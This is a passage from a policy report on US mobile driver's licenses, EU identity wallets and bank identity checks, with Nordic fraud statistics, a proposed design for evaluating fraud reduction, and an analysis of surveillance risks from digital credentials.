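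The trust service doesn't have to handle personal data, but it is still an attractive target. An attacker who added a false key to the list could sign credentials for invented people without breaking any cryptography or deceiving any state, and every bank that relied on the list would accept those credentials.

States also differ in where residents can keep an mDL. TSA's *Participating States and Eligible Digital IDs* gave this picture of 11 states in 2025:

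| Wallets offered | States |
|---|---|
| Apple, Google and Samsung | Arizona, Maryland |
| Apple and Google | Colorado, Georgia |
| Apple only | Hawaii, Ohio |
| A state app and at least one commercial wallet | California, Iowa |
| A state app only | Louisiana, New York, Utah |

Eight of the 11 used at least one commercial wallet. California has since added Samsung's, but the state's own app still accounts for about 900,000 of its 1.7 million active mobile driver's licenses, according to the California Governor's Office (2026).

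Commercial wallets spread quickly because they are already on people's phones. But their makers decide which online protocol a wallet supports and how it checks that the right person is holding the phone. A bank depends on these decisions but has little say in them.

### How many people have one

In March 2026, 20 states and one territory offered mobile driver's licenses (mDLs). According to the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, about 71.5 million people had access to an mDL and 8 million used one (Will, 2026, *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification*). Users therefore made up about one in nine people with access and a little over 2 percent of the US population.

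The Bulkhead Seat's *Finally TSA Now Accepts Digital IDs From Illinois Residents* lists the 20 states and Puerto Rico whose digital IDs TSA accepted in early 2026. The list does not include Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina or New Jersey, which together have close to 100 million residents.

GSA's figure for people with access is about half the population of the 20 states on the list. GSA may have left out children, people without a license or people without a supported phone. A bank should ask how GSA calculated the figure before using it to forecast demand.

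The number of states with mDLs has grown steadily but slowly. AAMVA counted about a dozen around 2024. By July 2026 there were 20 (PBS News, *4 things to know before adding your ID to your mobile wallet*, 2026). Indiana joined in September, though residents still need the physical license to drive (Tsui, *Indiana Is The Latest State To Embrace Digital Licenses*, 2026).

Connecticut followed on 17 November, and its launch shows how few uses a new mDL can have. Residents can use it at participating TSA checkpoints. Bars, restaurants and other businesses may accept it, but they can't verify it just by looking at the screen. Police will not accept it in place of the physical card, and voters can't use it at the polls, according to Newsroom America's *Connecticut Launches Mobile ID App for Driver's Licenses and ID Cards* (2026). None of these uses involves an online identity check, where AI-made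 documents cause harm.

California residents can log in to the motor vehicle agency's website with a mobile driver's license instead of a password, and community college students there can use one to start enrollment and access financial resources online. In Arizona, people can use theirs to transfer a vehicle title online.

The estimate of avoidable losses falls from $12 million to just under $1 million when the actual American share replaces the 30 percent assumed earlier. A bank that counts only fraud in newly opened accounts would avoid about 2 percent of that fraud instead of 24 percent.

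### The federal retreat of 2025

For a few months, the federal government had a policy of promoting digital identity. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed a cybersecurity order that encouraged agencies to accept digital identity documents for public benefits. It also told agencies to consider whether they could use federal grants to help states develop mobile driver's licenses.

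President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025. The White House said they risked abuse by enabling illegal immigrants to obtain public benefits improperly. The Biden order had not required anyone to issue a digital ID, and the agencies that issue mDLs already decide who may have a license, so it is hard to see how the provisions created the stated risk. In practice, the states lost the prospect of funding.

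The federal government continued to test and accept mDLs while leaving the states to pay for them. The next month, GSA hosted an industry day on mDLs, where its acting administrator called them "the future of digital identity verification", according to Route Fifty's *Government is making moves on mobile drivers licenses, GSA administrator says* (2025). NIST also kept its project with the banks going.

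In 2018 the Better Identity Coalition asked for $1 billion in federal grants over five years to help motor vehicle agencies issue digital identities. In 2023 it found that the federal government had spent more than that on identity verification, but mostly within separate programs such as unemployment insurance and tax collection.

### What Washington did in 2026

On 27 January 2026, Representatives Pete Sessions, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 7270, the *Stop Identity Fraud and Identity Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would have the Treasury give states grants to develop digital licenses and other credentials that follow NIST's guidelines. Its findings cite deepfakes as a reason for the bill, and guarding against them is a permitted use of the grants.

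States would have to spend at least 10 percent of a grant on helping people get the documents they need for a digital credential. They could not use the money to make digital credentials compulsory, to phase out physical cards or to issue credentials to unauthorized immigrants. The bill would not require any state to take part, and it does not specify the program's total funding.

The bill had not moved past its referral to three House committees by June, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Identity Fraud and Identity Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

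Banks that worked with NIST kept asking whether their regulators would allow them to use mDLs. FinCEN and the staffs of four banking regulators answered on 8 September. Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank may use an unexpired mDL to verify a new customer in a branch or online. The credential must show nationality or residence and carry a photograph or similar safeguard, as a plastic license does.

The agencies generally let a bank rely on a government-issued credential unless it shows signs of fraud. If a private company issued the credential, the bank must make sure that the company's authentication is as strong as the bank's own. The agencies' position on government credentials gives banks some legal reassurance about mDLs, but it doesn't help them judge whether a particular state enrolls people carefully.

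The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sent the guidance to its own examiners and to the banks it supervises, including small ones (OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2026)). That should reduce the risk that an examiner objects to a practice that headquarters has approved. But the agencies did not change the underlying rule, and banks remain responsible for knowing their customers. The consultancy Anderson Insights stressed this responsibility in *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance* (McConvey, 2026).

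On 22 September, GSA announced that people could use mobile driver's licenses to verify their identity at Login.gov, the federal government's shared login service. Will reports that GSA said this would provide extra protection against deepfakes and counterfeit documents. GSA had originally planned to add the licenses by March.

Login.gov has more than 100 million user accounts and serves 54 agencies and states, according to the *Login.gov Program Roadmap* (2025). The White House budget office has told federal agencies to use it. Until at least mid-2025, TSA was the only part of the federal government that accepted mobile driver's licenses, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov to accept passports soon, mDLs by next March*.

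At launch, Login.gov accepted mDLs only from Google's and Samsung's wallets, so a resident whose state offered only Apple's wallet could not use an mDL there. Apple's was probably left out because Apple uses a different online protocol. GSA says it is adding other wallets. Using an mDL is also optional, so the new check protects a person's Login.gov identity only if the other ways of proving that identity are hard to defeat.

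NIST published the second draft of its guide on 19 November, extending its advice to all organizations, not just banks. According to NIST, five of the ten largest US banks took part in the project. In its announcement, NIST (2026) acknowledged that there are still few ways to use a mobile driver's license (mDL).

### Utah's alternative

In a law passed in 2025, Utah tried to change what it means for a state to issue an identity. The law starts from the principle that a person's identity does not come from the government and that the state can only recognize and endorse it. This is why Utah uses the name "state-endorsed digital identity".

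A mobile driver's license (mDL) begins as a digital copy of a license, a permission to drive that the state can revoke. Utah's model separates identity from any such permission and lets people control how they use their digital identity. The law also protects people's choice to keep using physical documents and restricts the state from monitoring use of the digital identity.

Utah's endorsement model mostly concerns the balance of power between the state and the individual. It does not make impersonation much harder, because an impostor who fooled Utah's enrollment process with a deepfake would get an endorsement instead of a license, and a bank would accept either. The model may still help indirectly if people who distrust government IDs are more willing to adopt it, but Utah would need to show that they are.

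### Why banks hesitate

Regulators removed one obstacle by permitting banks to accept mobile driver's licenses. The next, according to *Five agencies say banks may accept mobile driver's licenses* (Pape, 2026), is whether banks can read them. Choong and colleagues found several reasons for caution in their work with large banks.

**Banks can't see how a state issued the credential.** A bank normally runs its own identity checks and can tighten them overnight when it notices a new attack. When it accepts an mDL, it depends on decisions that a state agency and a wallet company made earlier. A field in each mDL records whether the underlying license complies with REAL ID, so the bank can learn something about how the state issued the plastic card. But the bank can't tell from this field how the state later linked the card's owner to a phone, which is the step that attackers are most likely to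 target with a deepfake.

Choong and colleagues propose that states follow a common NIST profile for issuance and add signed information to each credential about how it was issued. A bank could then accept an mDL issued after an office visit but ask for more evidence if the holder had enrolled with a selfie. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains one of the presentation protocols, has published a proposed format for this information. A contributor to that work calls it essential because the United States has no other trust framework (Biometric Update's *OpenID Foundation publishes papers on standardizing US mDLs as verifiable credentials*).

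Wallets check the holder in different ways, and the bank often can't tell whether a wallet required a biometric or only the phone's PIN. Choong and colleagues expect that banks without this information will ask for a selfie every time and compare it on their own servers, which would expose the banks to injection attacks again. An international standards group is working on a way for a bank to request a particular kind of holder check, and the FIDO Alliance is developing criteria for certifying wallets.

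**The standards have been unstable.** To accept every wallet, a bank's software has to support two presentation protocols. While NIST was building its laboratory bank, four of the specifications it used changed substantially, and its engineers had to keep updating the system. The main protocol NIST used is now final, but the Digital Credentials API, which connects websites to wallets, was still an early draft in March 2026, even though Chrome and Safari had begun to support it. A large bank is unlikely to adopt software for millions of customers if it may need rebuilding within a year.

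**Few customers have an mDL, partly because few businesses accept one.** Choong and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, and Jorgensen used the same phrase in Arizona about two years earlier. A bank that adds mDLs today must pay for software and staff training and keep its existing checks for nearly everyone else. Teale (2026) reported in *Mobile IDs are an 'easy sell,' but state leaders urge more education* that uptake was still relatively low in September 2026.

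Governments can break the deadlock more easily than banks, because they don't need a quick return. States have made their own websites accept mDLs, and Arizona and California have developed free reader software for shops. Login.gov could do more than either of these efforts, since it gives people in every participating state a reason to want an mDL. But businesses lack awareness too. A member of NIST's project told Biometric Update in July that few relying parties knew what to do with the technology.

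Choong and colleagues estimate that adoption in a regulated business takes several years and advise banks to begin research and pilots now. A sensible pilot would run in a state with many mDL holders and measure how many applicants choose the credential, how many give up and how many of the resulting accounts turn out to be fraudulent.

### Europe and America side by side

The two systems use similar technology but assign responsibility very differently. Neither automatically recognizes the other's credentials.

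| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to offer a credential | Every member state must offer a wallet by 24 December 2026 | None; each state decides |
| Issuer of the identity | National authorities or bodies acting for them | State motor vehicle agencies |
| Wallet provider | The member state, or a provider it mandates or recognizes; certification is compulsory | Apple, Google, Samsung or the state; no compulsory national certification |
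| Who must accept it | Public services, very large platforms, and many private services from December 2027 | Nobody under federal law; TSA and Login.gov accept some mDLs |
| Relying party registration | Compulsory, with a declaration of the data requested | No national register; few programs register relying parties |
| Privacy rules | EU data protection law and specific rules for wallets | TSA conditions, AAMVA guidelines and varying state laws, some of which limit issuer tracking |
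| Adoption | Three countries had delivered a wallet by September 2026; tens of millions of people use older national systems | 8 million users in March 2026; at least 22 states by December |

Europe has the better answer to the deadlock over adoption. By the end of 2027, many European banks will need software that can read a wallet, whether or not their customers ask for it. Using the same software to replace photos of identity cards will cost them little more. An American bank has to justify the whole expense by the few customers who have an mDL.

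However, neither the EU nor the United States clearly requires a bank to accept a signed credential when someone opens an account. The EU's duty to accept credentials may not cover applicants, and the American guidance leaves the choice to the bank.

Europe also protects holders better against fake relying parties. An American who receives a request from a fake lender usually has to spot the fraud without help, while an EU wallet can check whether the lender is registered.

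The American system's main advantage is that a bank can refuse mDLs. If criminals learn to fool one state's enrollment app, a bank can stop accepting that state's mDLs the same day. A European bank with a duty to accept wallets would generally have to wait for the responsible government to suspend the compromised one. An American bank can use this freedom well only if it knows how each state enrolls people and hears quickly about failures, and at present it often lacks both kinds of information.

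The European design looks stronger against AI-made documents, because a credential can't stop an attack at a bank that never asks for it. That depends on member states delivering wallets with sound enrollment, which most have not yet done. American regulators could get much of the same benefit without a national ID by requiring large banks to be able to accept mDLs when customers open accounts, while letting the banks refuse credentials from any state whose enrollment they have good reason to distrust.

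## Measuring whether fraud falls

Supporters of making banks accept digital credentials assume that fraud will then fall. Mobile driver's licenses and EU wallets are too new to test this, so the best evidence comes from the Nordic countries and Estonia, where most adults have used an electronic identity for years. These countries still lose large sums to fraud. In Sweden, which publishes unusually detailed figures, criminals gain much less by misusing someone's identity than by persuading the real person to log in or pay.

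### Sweden's fraud figures

By January 2024, 99.4 percent of people in Sweden aged 18 to 67 had a BankID, according to *Motverka bedrägerier* (2024), a presentation by the company that runs the system. Like an mDL, a BankID depends on the holder's phone and a way to unlock it.

The table uses Swedish police estimates of how much criminals gain from the frauds that victims report, published in *Brottsvinsterna för bedrägeribrottsligheten 2025* (Polismyndigheten, 2026). "Identity fraud" combines three police categories: purchases, loans and other uses of someone else's identity. "Vishing" is phone fraud, in which the caller usually poses as a bank or public agency and gets the victim to use BankID.

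| Year | All fraud (SEK million) | Identity fraud | Vishing | Investment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,222 | 659 | 157 | 872 |
| 2021 | 4,615 | 729 | 339 | 759 |
| 2022 | 5,830 | 821 | 619 | 1,239 |
| 2023 | 7,477 | 382 | 708 | 2,325 |
| 2024 | 6,293 | 516 | 425 | 1,701 |
| 2025 | 5,692 | 524 | 320 | 1,596 |

In Sweden, identity fraud fell by about 20 percent from 2020 to 2025, while fraud as a whole rose by 35 percent. That would make sense if electronic identity made people harder to impersonate but no harder to deceive. However, BankID was already widespread in 2020, so its adoption can't explain much of the change, and nobody knows how much Sweden would have lost to fraud without it.

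The categories also mix forged identities with other kinds of fraud. The police define identity fraud as using another person's identity, such as their name or personal data, without authorization, so a case may involve a fake ID card, stolen data or a misused BankID. If a relative uses someone's BankID without permission, the police may count it as "other fraud", along with forged employment contracts and powers of attorney. The figures therefore can't show how much criminals gained with fake identity documents, let alone AI-made ones.

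Criminals' gains from loans and credit purchases in someone else's name changed most sharply, falling from SEK 414 million in 2022 to SEK 114 million in 2023. In January 2023 Sweden began to require strong authentication for online invoice purchases, including "buy now, pay later" services, according to the Riksbank's *Banks have a major responsibility for consumer protection*. The timing suggests that making shops check identity helped. But gains rose again to SEK 274 million in 2024 while the rule was still in force, and the category also covers ordinary loans. The police estimate these gains from a sample of reports, so the figures are somewhat uncertain.

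A fall in loan fraud may have a cause other than BankID. Augustin (2026) reports in *Polisen stoppar lyckad miljardinsats* that the police and about 30 banks stopped suspected loan fraud worth SEK 1.8 billion in one year. That is more than six times what criminals gained in 2025 from loans taken out in stolen identities, although suspected loan fraud doesn't always involve a stolen identity. The police are now ending the scheme over the banks' objections. If loan fraud rises afterward while BankID stays the same, the scheme was probably responsible for much of any earlier fall.

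Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor, collects separate data from payment companies. In the first half of 2025 they reported just under 143,000 frauds worth almost SEK 575 million, according to Finansinspektionen's *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026). Criminals made about 80 percent of these payments themselves, without the customer's consent. But frauds in which they manipulated the customer into paying accounted for about 65 percent of the money. Consumers bore 70 percent of all losses, partly because banks often don't have to refund a payment the customer approved.

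Finansinspektionen's *Motverkande av bedrägerier i betaltjänster* (2024) concludes that better security led criminals to manipulate customers instead of exploiting technical weaknesses. Latvia's central bank found a similar pattern. Its *Fraud in Payments* (2026) reports that 89 percent of the country's fraudulent electronic payments in 2025 had passed secure user authentication.

### How Sweden linked the login screen to the phone

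Sweden's most relevant security change was a response to phone fraud. BankID's *Secure start will be mandatory from 1 May 2024* (2022) describes the problem. A typical attack worked like this:

1. The criminal opened a login page on his own computer and entered the victim's personal identity number.
2. The website sent a login request to BankID.
3. The criminal phoned the victim, posed as her bank, and told her to open the BankID app and enter her code.
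4. The website logged in the criminal's computer.

The victim had used her own BankID on her own phone, so the check identified her correctly. But the website couldn't detect that she wasn't at the computer where the login began. The identity number gave little protection, because Swedish search services make these numbers public, according to *Threat assessment for Sweden's banks* (2026) by Finance Sweden, the banks' trade group.

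"Secure start" connects the two devices. On a computer, the website shows an animated QR code that the user must scan with the BankID app. On the user's phone, it launches the app directly. A victim at home can't scan a code on a criminal's screen in another city. Some websites already used static QR codes, but a criminal could send the victim a picture of one. An animated code keeps changing, so a picture of it soon stops working.

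A criminal could defeat the method by building a fake website that copies the changing code onto the victim's screen in real time. The Bluetooth distance check in NIST's laboratory bank would stop that attack.

Neither check helps if the victim transfers the money herself or has given the criminal remote control of her computer, a method that Finance Sweden also describes.

BankID said in 2022 that most fraud involving its system took place on websites without secure start. This alone does not show that secure start reduces fraud. If most websites lacked it at the time, most fraud would have happened on them even if secure start made no difference. A fair comparison would need the number of frauds per million logins on websites with and without it.

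### What happened to phone fraud

Secure start became compulsory on 1 May 2024. Criminals' gains from vishing fell 55 percent, from SEK 708 million in 2023 to SEK 320 million in 2025. Finance Sweden rounds the drop up to about 60 percent.

Monthly figures in Polismyndigheten's *Lägesbild december 2024* (2025) make it harder to credit the deadline:

| Period | 2023 (SEK million) | 2024 (SEK million) | Change |
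|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 220 | 159 | −28% |
| May to December | 488 | 268 | −45% |

Criminals' gains were already well below the previous year's level before the deadline. The larger fall afterward partly reflects an unusually high figure for August 2023, when criminals took more than SEK 100 million. Excluding August from both years, gains for May through December were 40 percent lower in 2024 than in 2023. Monthly gains in 2024 were lowest in May, at SEK 24 million, but then stayed between SEK 31 million and SEK 44 million for the rest of the year.

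Websites could adopt secure start before they had to, so an early fall in fraud doesn't show that it failed. The change was also incomplete after the deadline. BankID's *Support for static QR ends* (2025) shows that the current version of its service still accepted static codes until the end of April 2025. Telephone services can't show a code, so BankID had promised them a separate solution and at least a year to adopt it. Nobody can separate the effect of secure start from the general trend without knowing when each website switched.

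Swedish banks announced their own measures in the same month, which makes the effect even harder to measure. Finance Sweden describes payment delays, extra limits on amounts and, in some cases, a requirement to also show a passport or national ID card. In their summary for 2024, the police say that limits in Swish, Sweden's mobile payment service, and closer monitoring of transactions likely caused the fall. They don't credit secure start. Finansinspektionen likewise credits limits and delays, along with greater public awareness.

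Completed vishing frauds, estimated by subtracting attempts from all reported cases, fell about 14 percent, from roughly 8,800 in 2023 to 7,600 in 2025. The average gain from each fell more steeply over the same period, from about SEK 80,000 to SEK 42,000. The number of people who lost more than SEK 1 million to vishing fell from 87 to 28.

Most of the improvement therefore came from smaller losses per fraud, which limits and delays should produce. Secure start could have contributed, because a criminal who can't log in as the victim has less control over how much the victim transfers. But if it had been the main cause, the number of successful frauds would probably have fallen more.

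Finance Sweden says the police regard the banks' program as the main reason for the fall. But in its April 2026 analysis, Polismyndigheten, the Swedish police authority, lists police work, cooperation with the banks and investigative journalism only as possible causes. It says nobody can determine scientifically which measures mattered, because too many started at once and there were no control groups. Its 2025 analysis also mentioned the unstable economy.

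### Signs that criminals changed methods

Since late 2024, more Swedish criminals have been visiting victims at home, posing as company or agency staff to steal valuables, bank cards or access to BankID. Finance Sweden expects more such visits as banks block other methods.

In-person thefts of BankID also increased in 2025. A criminal somehow learns the code of a taxi driver or someone in a bar, borrows their phone, and uses it to create a new BankID on his own phone. The system requires the two phones to be next to each other, which stops a remote attacker but not someone holding both phones.

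Police data show that criminals' gains from vishing (phone fraud) fell by SEK 105 million between 2024 and 2025, while gains from romance fraud rose by SEK 179 million and those from fraudulent advertisements by SEK 191 million. Nobody has shown that the same criminals switched from phone fraud to these other kinds, but an evaluation that counted only phone fraud would miss the increases. Fraud as a whole fell by about SEK 600 million that year, so the drop in phone fraud was more than a shift to other methods.

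### Denmark, Estonia and Norway

The other countries' published figures support fewer conclusions. Denmark replaced its older national login, NemID, with MitID between 2021 and 2023. According to NCIK's *Årsrapport om it-relateret økonomisk kriminalitet anmeldt i 2025*, the Danish police unit for online economic crime received around 26,000 reports a year in 2021 and 2022, 35,100 in 2023 and 39,670 in 2024. Reports then fell by 27 percent to 28,960 in 2025. The rise through 2024 shows that a country can introduce a new national identity system without an immediate fall in reported fraud. It doesn't show that MitID failed, because the police count many frauds that involve no login.

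Danish banks' own figures measure fraud more directly. B.T.'s *Færre er blevet narret til at sende penge til svindlere i 2026* (2026) reports that criminals took DKK 38 million through online banking fraud in the first half of 2026, 16 percent less than before. Vishing was the most common method. But *Scammers' favorite trick* (2026), from the Danish finance workers' union Finansforbundet, reports that losses from one type of scam rose from DKK 9.7 million to DKK 17.4 million in the second half of 2025. This scam appears to be the call in which a supposed bank employee or police officer tells the victim to move money to a "secure account".

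Estonian residents have had chip-based identity cards since 2002 and now also use phone-based identities. Fraud losses still reached a record of more than €29 million in 2025, according to The Baltic Times' *SEB successfully stopped over half of all fraud attempts in 2025* (2026). Telephone scams were the most common kind. Few countries have had a strong electronic identity for longer, so Estonia's losses are a reason not to expect one to solve fraud in general. The total doesn't show how much fraud involved forged identities, which Estonia's system may prevent very well.

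Norway's BankID, a separate system from Sweden's, has 4.7 million users in a population of about 5.6 million. Klar Tale's *Svindlere tok 438 millioner kroner på et halvt år* (2026) reports losses of NOK 438 million in the first half of 2026 and says banks stopped far more. Finans Norge's *Norske bankers bekjempelse av svindel* (2026) gives some credit to a shared system that phone companies launched in November 2024 to block scam calls. The banking group also thinks wider use of the BankID app may have helped. Blocking calls keeps criminals from speaking to victims, so it could reduce losses without any change to identity checks.

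Norwegians also disagree about whether the Norwegian or the Swedish BankID is safer. In an opinion article, Digi.no's *BankID* (2026), the head of the company behind the Norwegian system rejects a security expert's claim that the Swedish one resists phishing better. He argues that outsiders don't know the details of the design and that each system has its own strengths. Both operators could help settle the question by publishing the number of frauds per million logins, using the same definition of fraud.

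Finland provides a rough comparison for Sweden. According to Finance Finland's *Total value of attempted digital fraud climbed to 148 million*, Finns lost €72.5 million to digital fraud in 2025, about 13 percent more than the year before, while Swedish criminals' estimated gains fell by 10 percent. The Swedish decline may therefore be due to something Sweden did rather than a quiet year across the region. But Finnish banks and Swedish police count different things, and the comparison doesn't show which Swedish measure worked.

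### Claims by vendors and trade groups

The value of a claim about fraud depends on how it defines fraud. Biometric Update's *NFC-based IDV with liveness delivers zero fraud, fewer support calls* covers a webinar in which BankID Norway appeared with iProov, which supplies BankID's face checks. Users activate BankID by reading the chip in an identity document and passing a liveness check. More than a million have done so with iProov's product.

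Reading a chip and checking a live face should prevent most impersonation with AI-made documents, so a very low fraud rate is plausible. "Zero fraud" is harder to establish. If investigators examined a million activations, could recognize every fraud, and found none, the true rate would probably be below 3 per million. If they could recognize only one fraud in ten, the true rate could be as high as 30 per million. The operator might also not count cases in which a criminal tricked a victim into enrolling for him.

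Fraud rates can mislead too. *Payment Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the Nordic software company Tieto, says that fraud fell from 0.13 to 0.10 cases per 100,000 account transactions in 2025. Because these figures are rounded, the fall could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 percent. The rate can also fall because people make more legitimate payments, and Tieto says payment activity reached new highs that year. The rate counts cases, so it doesn't show how much money was lost.

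A bank's results may not reflect those of the country. SEB, a large bank in Estonia, said that 15 percent fewer of its customers fell victim to fraud in 2025 and credited its monitoring system, but Estonia's total fraud losses reached a record that year. SEB may have protected its customers better, or criminals may have moved to customers of other banks, and SEB's figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

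Official statistics also have weaknesses. Finansinspektionen warned in 2024 that payment companies report only completed frauds, so its data can't show which company or method stops the most attempts. Later corrections can also change a trend. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* cited more than SEK 1 billion in payment fraud for the first half of 2024, but the 36 percent fall that Finansinspektionen later reported implies about SEK 900 million for that period.

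Police counts depend on whether people report fraud. Swedish police saw clear peaks in vishing reports when journalists covered the subject. Of the roughly 32,800 vishing reports in 2025, about 25,200 were of attempted fraud, so a rise in reports may mean that more people recognized a scam and hung up.

### Results from mDLs and EU wallets

No bank or agency appears to have published a controlled study of whether accepting mDLs or EU wallets reduces fraud. NIST's laboratory bank and the early European pilots tested the technology, not its effect on fraud. Login.gov began accepting mDLs only in September.

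The first results from real use will probably look excellent even if the credential prevents nothing. Suppose a bank opens 100,000 accounts a year with photos of ID cards, and 500 turn out to be fraudulent. The next year it also accepts mDLs. Twenty percent of its new customers use one, all of them honest, while the criminals keep sending photos:

| | Accounts opened | Fraudulent accounts | Fraud per 1,000 accounts |
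|---|---|---|---|
| Before: photo only | 100,000 | 500 | 5.0 |
| After: mDL | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After: photo | 80,000 | 500 | 6.25 |
| After: both routes together | 100,000 | 500 | 5.0 |

The useful comparison is between fraud on all accounts before and after the change, including accounts whose holders never used the new credential. If the bank looked only at customers who used an mDL, it could truthfully announce that it had found no fraud among them while losing just as much money as before.

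### How to run a proper evaluation

A good trial has to change what a bank accepts from people who show no credential. The bank could ask them to read a passport chip or visit a branch instead of sending a photo. If the bank only adds the mDL as an option, the trial measures convenience more than protection.

Regulators could stagger the change. Suppose 40 banks agree to take part and an evaluator randomly divides them into four groups. One group makes the change every six months, and the groups still waiting provide the comparison:

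Effect = change in fraud rate at banks that switched − change at banks still waiting

If fraud falls from 5 to 3 per 1,000 new accounts at the banks that switched and from 5 to 4.5 at the others, the estimated effect of switching is a reduction of 1.5 per 1,000. The other 0.5 of the drop would probably have happened anyway. States could stagger the change in the same way, although there are fewer states than banks and they differ more from one another.

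The formula overstates the reduction in fraud if criminals move to the waiting banks. Suppose fraud at those banks rises from 5 to 7 because criminals have left the first group, where it falls to 3. The formula gives a reduction of 4, even though total fraud may not have changed. The evaluator therefore also needs the total across all 40 banks, and ideally figures from a region where no bank has switched.

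Every participating bank would have to record the same things:

| What to count | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts per 1,000 opened, for each way of proving identity and in total | Shows whether fraud fell or only changed route |
| Money lost per 1,000 accounts | A few large frauds can outweigh many small ones |
| How each criminal succeeded: a forged document, a wrongly issued credential, a stolen phone or a deceived customer | Separates impersonation from manipulation |
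| Fraud through branches, phone support and account recovery | Catches criminals who changed channel |
| Attempts that the bank stopped | Shows whether criminals tried less or failed more often |
| Honest applicants whom the bank rejected, or who gave up, per 1,000 | A check that turns away many customers can also reduce fraud |

False rejections are hard to count because a bank may never learn that a rejected applicant was honest. It could offer a random sample of rejected applicants a free in-person check. Criminals would mostly stay away, so the number of people who came would be a minimum figure for wrongful rejections. The bank should compare the results by age and type of phone, since the rate can be much higher in one group even when the average is low.

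The trial would also need to be large. At the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance and 80 percent power), detecting a fall from 5 to 2.5 fraudulent accounts per 1,000 requires about 9,400 accounts in each group, and detecting a fall from 5 to 4.5 requires about 300,000. These figures hold only if frauds are independent of each other. One gang may open dozens of accounts at the same bank in a week, so a trial that assigns whole banks needs considerably more accounts, spread across many banks.

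Follow-up should last at least a year, because a criminal with an invented identity may behave like a good customer for months before borrowing money and disappearing. Banks would also need to agree on definitions before the trial starts and let someone other than the credential's supplier analyze the data.

Login.gov could offer a cheaper test. It is adding wallets in stages, so residents of some states could use a mobile driver's license on the site earlier than residents of others. An evaluator could compare fraud in the two groups of states before and after the first group gains access. The effect would probably be too small to detect while applicants can still choose another way to prove who they are. If the agency later made the alternatives stricter, it could introduce the change in a few randomly chosen states first.

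## Limiting surveillance

An evaluator who wants to know whether digital credentials reduce fraud needs records of who used them and where. Someone else could use the same records to find out which clinic Maria contacted, which websites she visited and when she bought alcohol. A plastic license rarely creates such records. When she shows one, only she and the person checking it know, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out in *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm*. More people could learn about her use of a digital credential:

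| Who could watch | What they could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer | When and where she uses the credential | A check that never contacts the issuer |
| The wallet provider | Her full history, if the wallet sends it to a server | A history that stays on the phone |
| One relying party | The data she shares, and each time she returns | Selective disclosure and pseudonyms |
| Several relying parties | That the same person visited all of them | Unlinkability |
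| Police with legal process | Anything the others stored, and the history on her phone | Fewer records and limits on searches |

### Issuer tracking

The international mDL standard describes two ways to deliver the data. With device retrieval, Maria's phone sends the signed record, and the relying party checks it with a public key it already has. With server retrieval, the relying party fetches the data from the issuing state, which then learns that someone checked her license and may also learn when and where.

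In 2025 more than 80 organizations and experts signed a statement called "No Phone Home". They included the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), state legislators and heads of digital identity companies. The statement, reproduced in Commsrisk's *Experts and NGOs Back ‘No Phone Home’ Campaign Against Digital ID*, calls for identity systems that have no technical ability to track use. The signatories object even to an inactive tracking feature because they expect someone to switch it on eventually. A mobile driver's license (mDL) can meet the international standard and still contain a tracking feature that users can't see, according to Biometric Update's *‘mDL don’t phone home’*. Utah's privacy officer was among those who raised this problem.

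AAMVA has since prohibited server retrieval in its guidelines, a step that the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* welcomes. NIST's laboratory bank doesn't support server retrieval either. Choong and colleagues explain that device retrieval keeps the issuer from being notified each time someone uses an mDL.

MATTR's *Thoughts on solving modern identity challenges* (2025), a reply from a credential software company, calls the debate timely and essential. But it describes the principle more narrowly than the campaign does, as a rule that systems should not require every verification to contact the issuer. A system that offers server retrieval as an option would satisfy MATTR's rule but not the campaign's. The campaign's version seems better for mDLs, because the state's signature already proves that the data are genuine. Contacting the issuer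 mainly adds fresher information, and there are more private ways to get that.

Checking for revocation can reintroduce issuer tracking. If the bank asks the state whether Maria's credential is still valid, the state learns where she is using it. The bank can avoid this by downloading the whole revocation list and looking her up privately. With one bit for each of California's 1.7 million active mDLs, the list would be only about 210 kilobytes. Very short expiry periods also prevent this tracking, because the bank then has nothing to look up.

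### Wallet providers, relying parties and the police

A wallet provider writes the software that handles every presentation, so it could record all of them. Choong and colleagues advise banks to use wallets that keep the presentation history on the phone, or at least encrypt it if they copy it to a server. EU law lets providers collect only the data they need to run the wallet. They can't combine that data with data from their other services unless the user asks them to or the wallet requires it.

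These are mostly rules about behavior, and users can't easily see whether a provider follows them. That is one reason epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, distrusts wallets from large technology companies. Its submission to the German parliament, *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)* (Lohninger and Zimmermann, 2026), asks Germany to bar such companies from operating wallets and to make the state's wallet run on phones that don't depend on those companies.

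A single relying party can learn a lot about a user without tracking technology by asking for more data than it needs. *Digital identity wallets* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy authority, warns that wallets make oversharing easier than paper does. A tap takes less thought than filling in a form. EU wallets must be able to generate pseudonyms for sites that only need to recognize a returning user. A relying party can't refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the user.

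Pseudonyms protect people only if nobody can reverse them. Sitouah and colleagues cite researchers who argue that privileged bodies could trace the pseudonyms planned for EU wallets, which could expose whistleblowers to retaliation. Lohninger and Zimmermann list the lack of pseudonyms among the faults of Germany's bill.

Police can obtain only the records that someone has kept. According to Choong and colleagues, US banks must keep some customer data for seven years after an account closes. This requirement still applies when a customer uses a digital credential, although the bank's suppliers can often delete their copies sooner.

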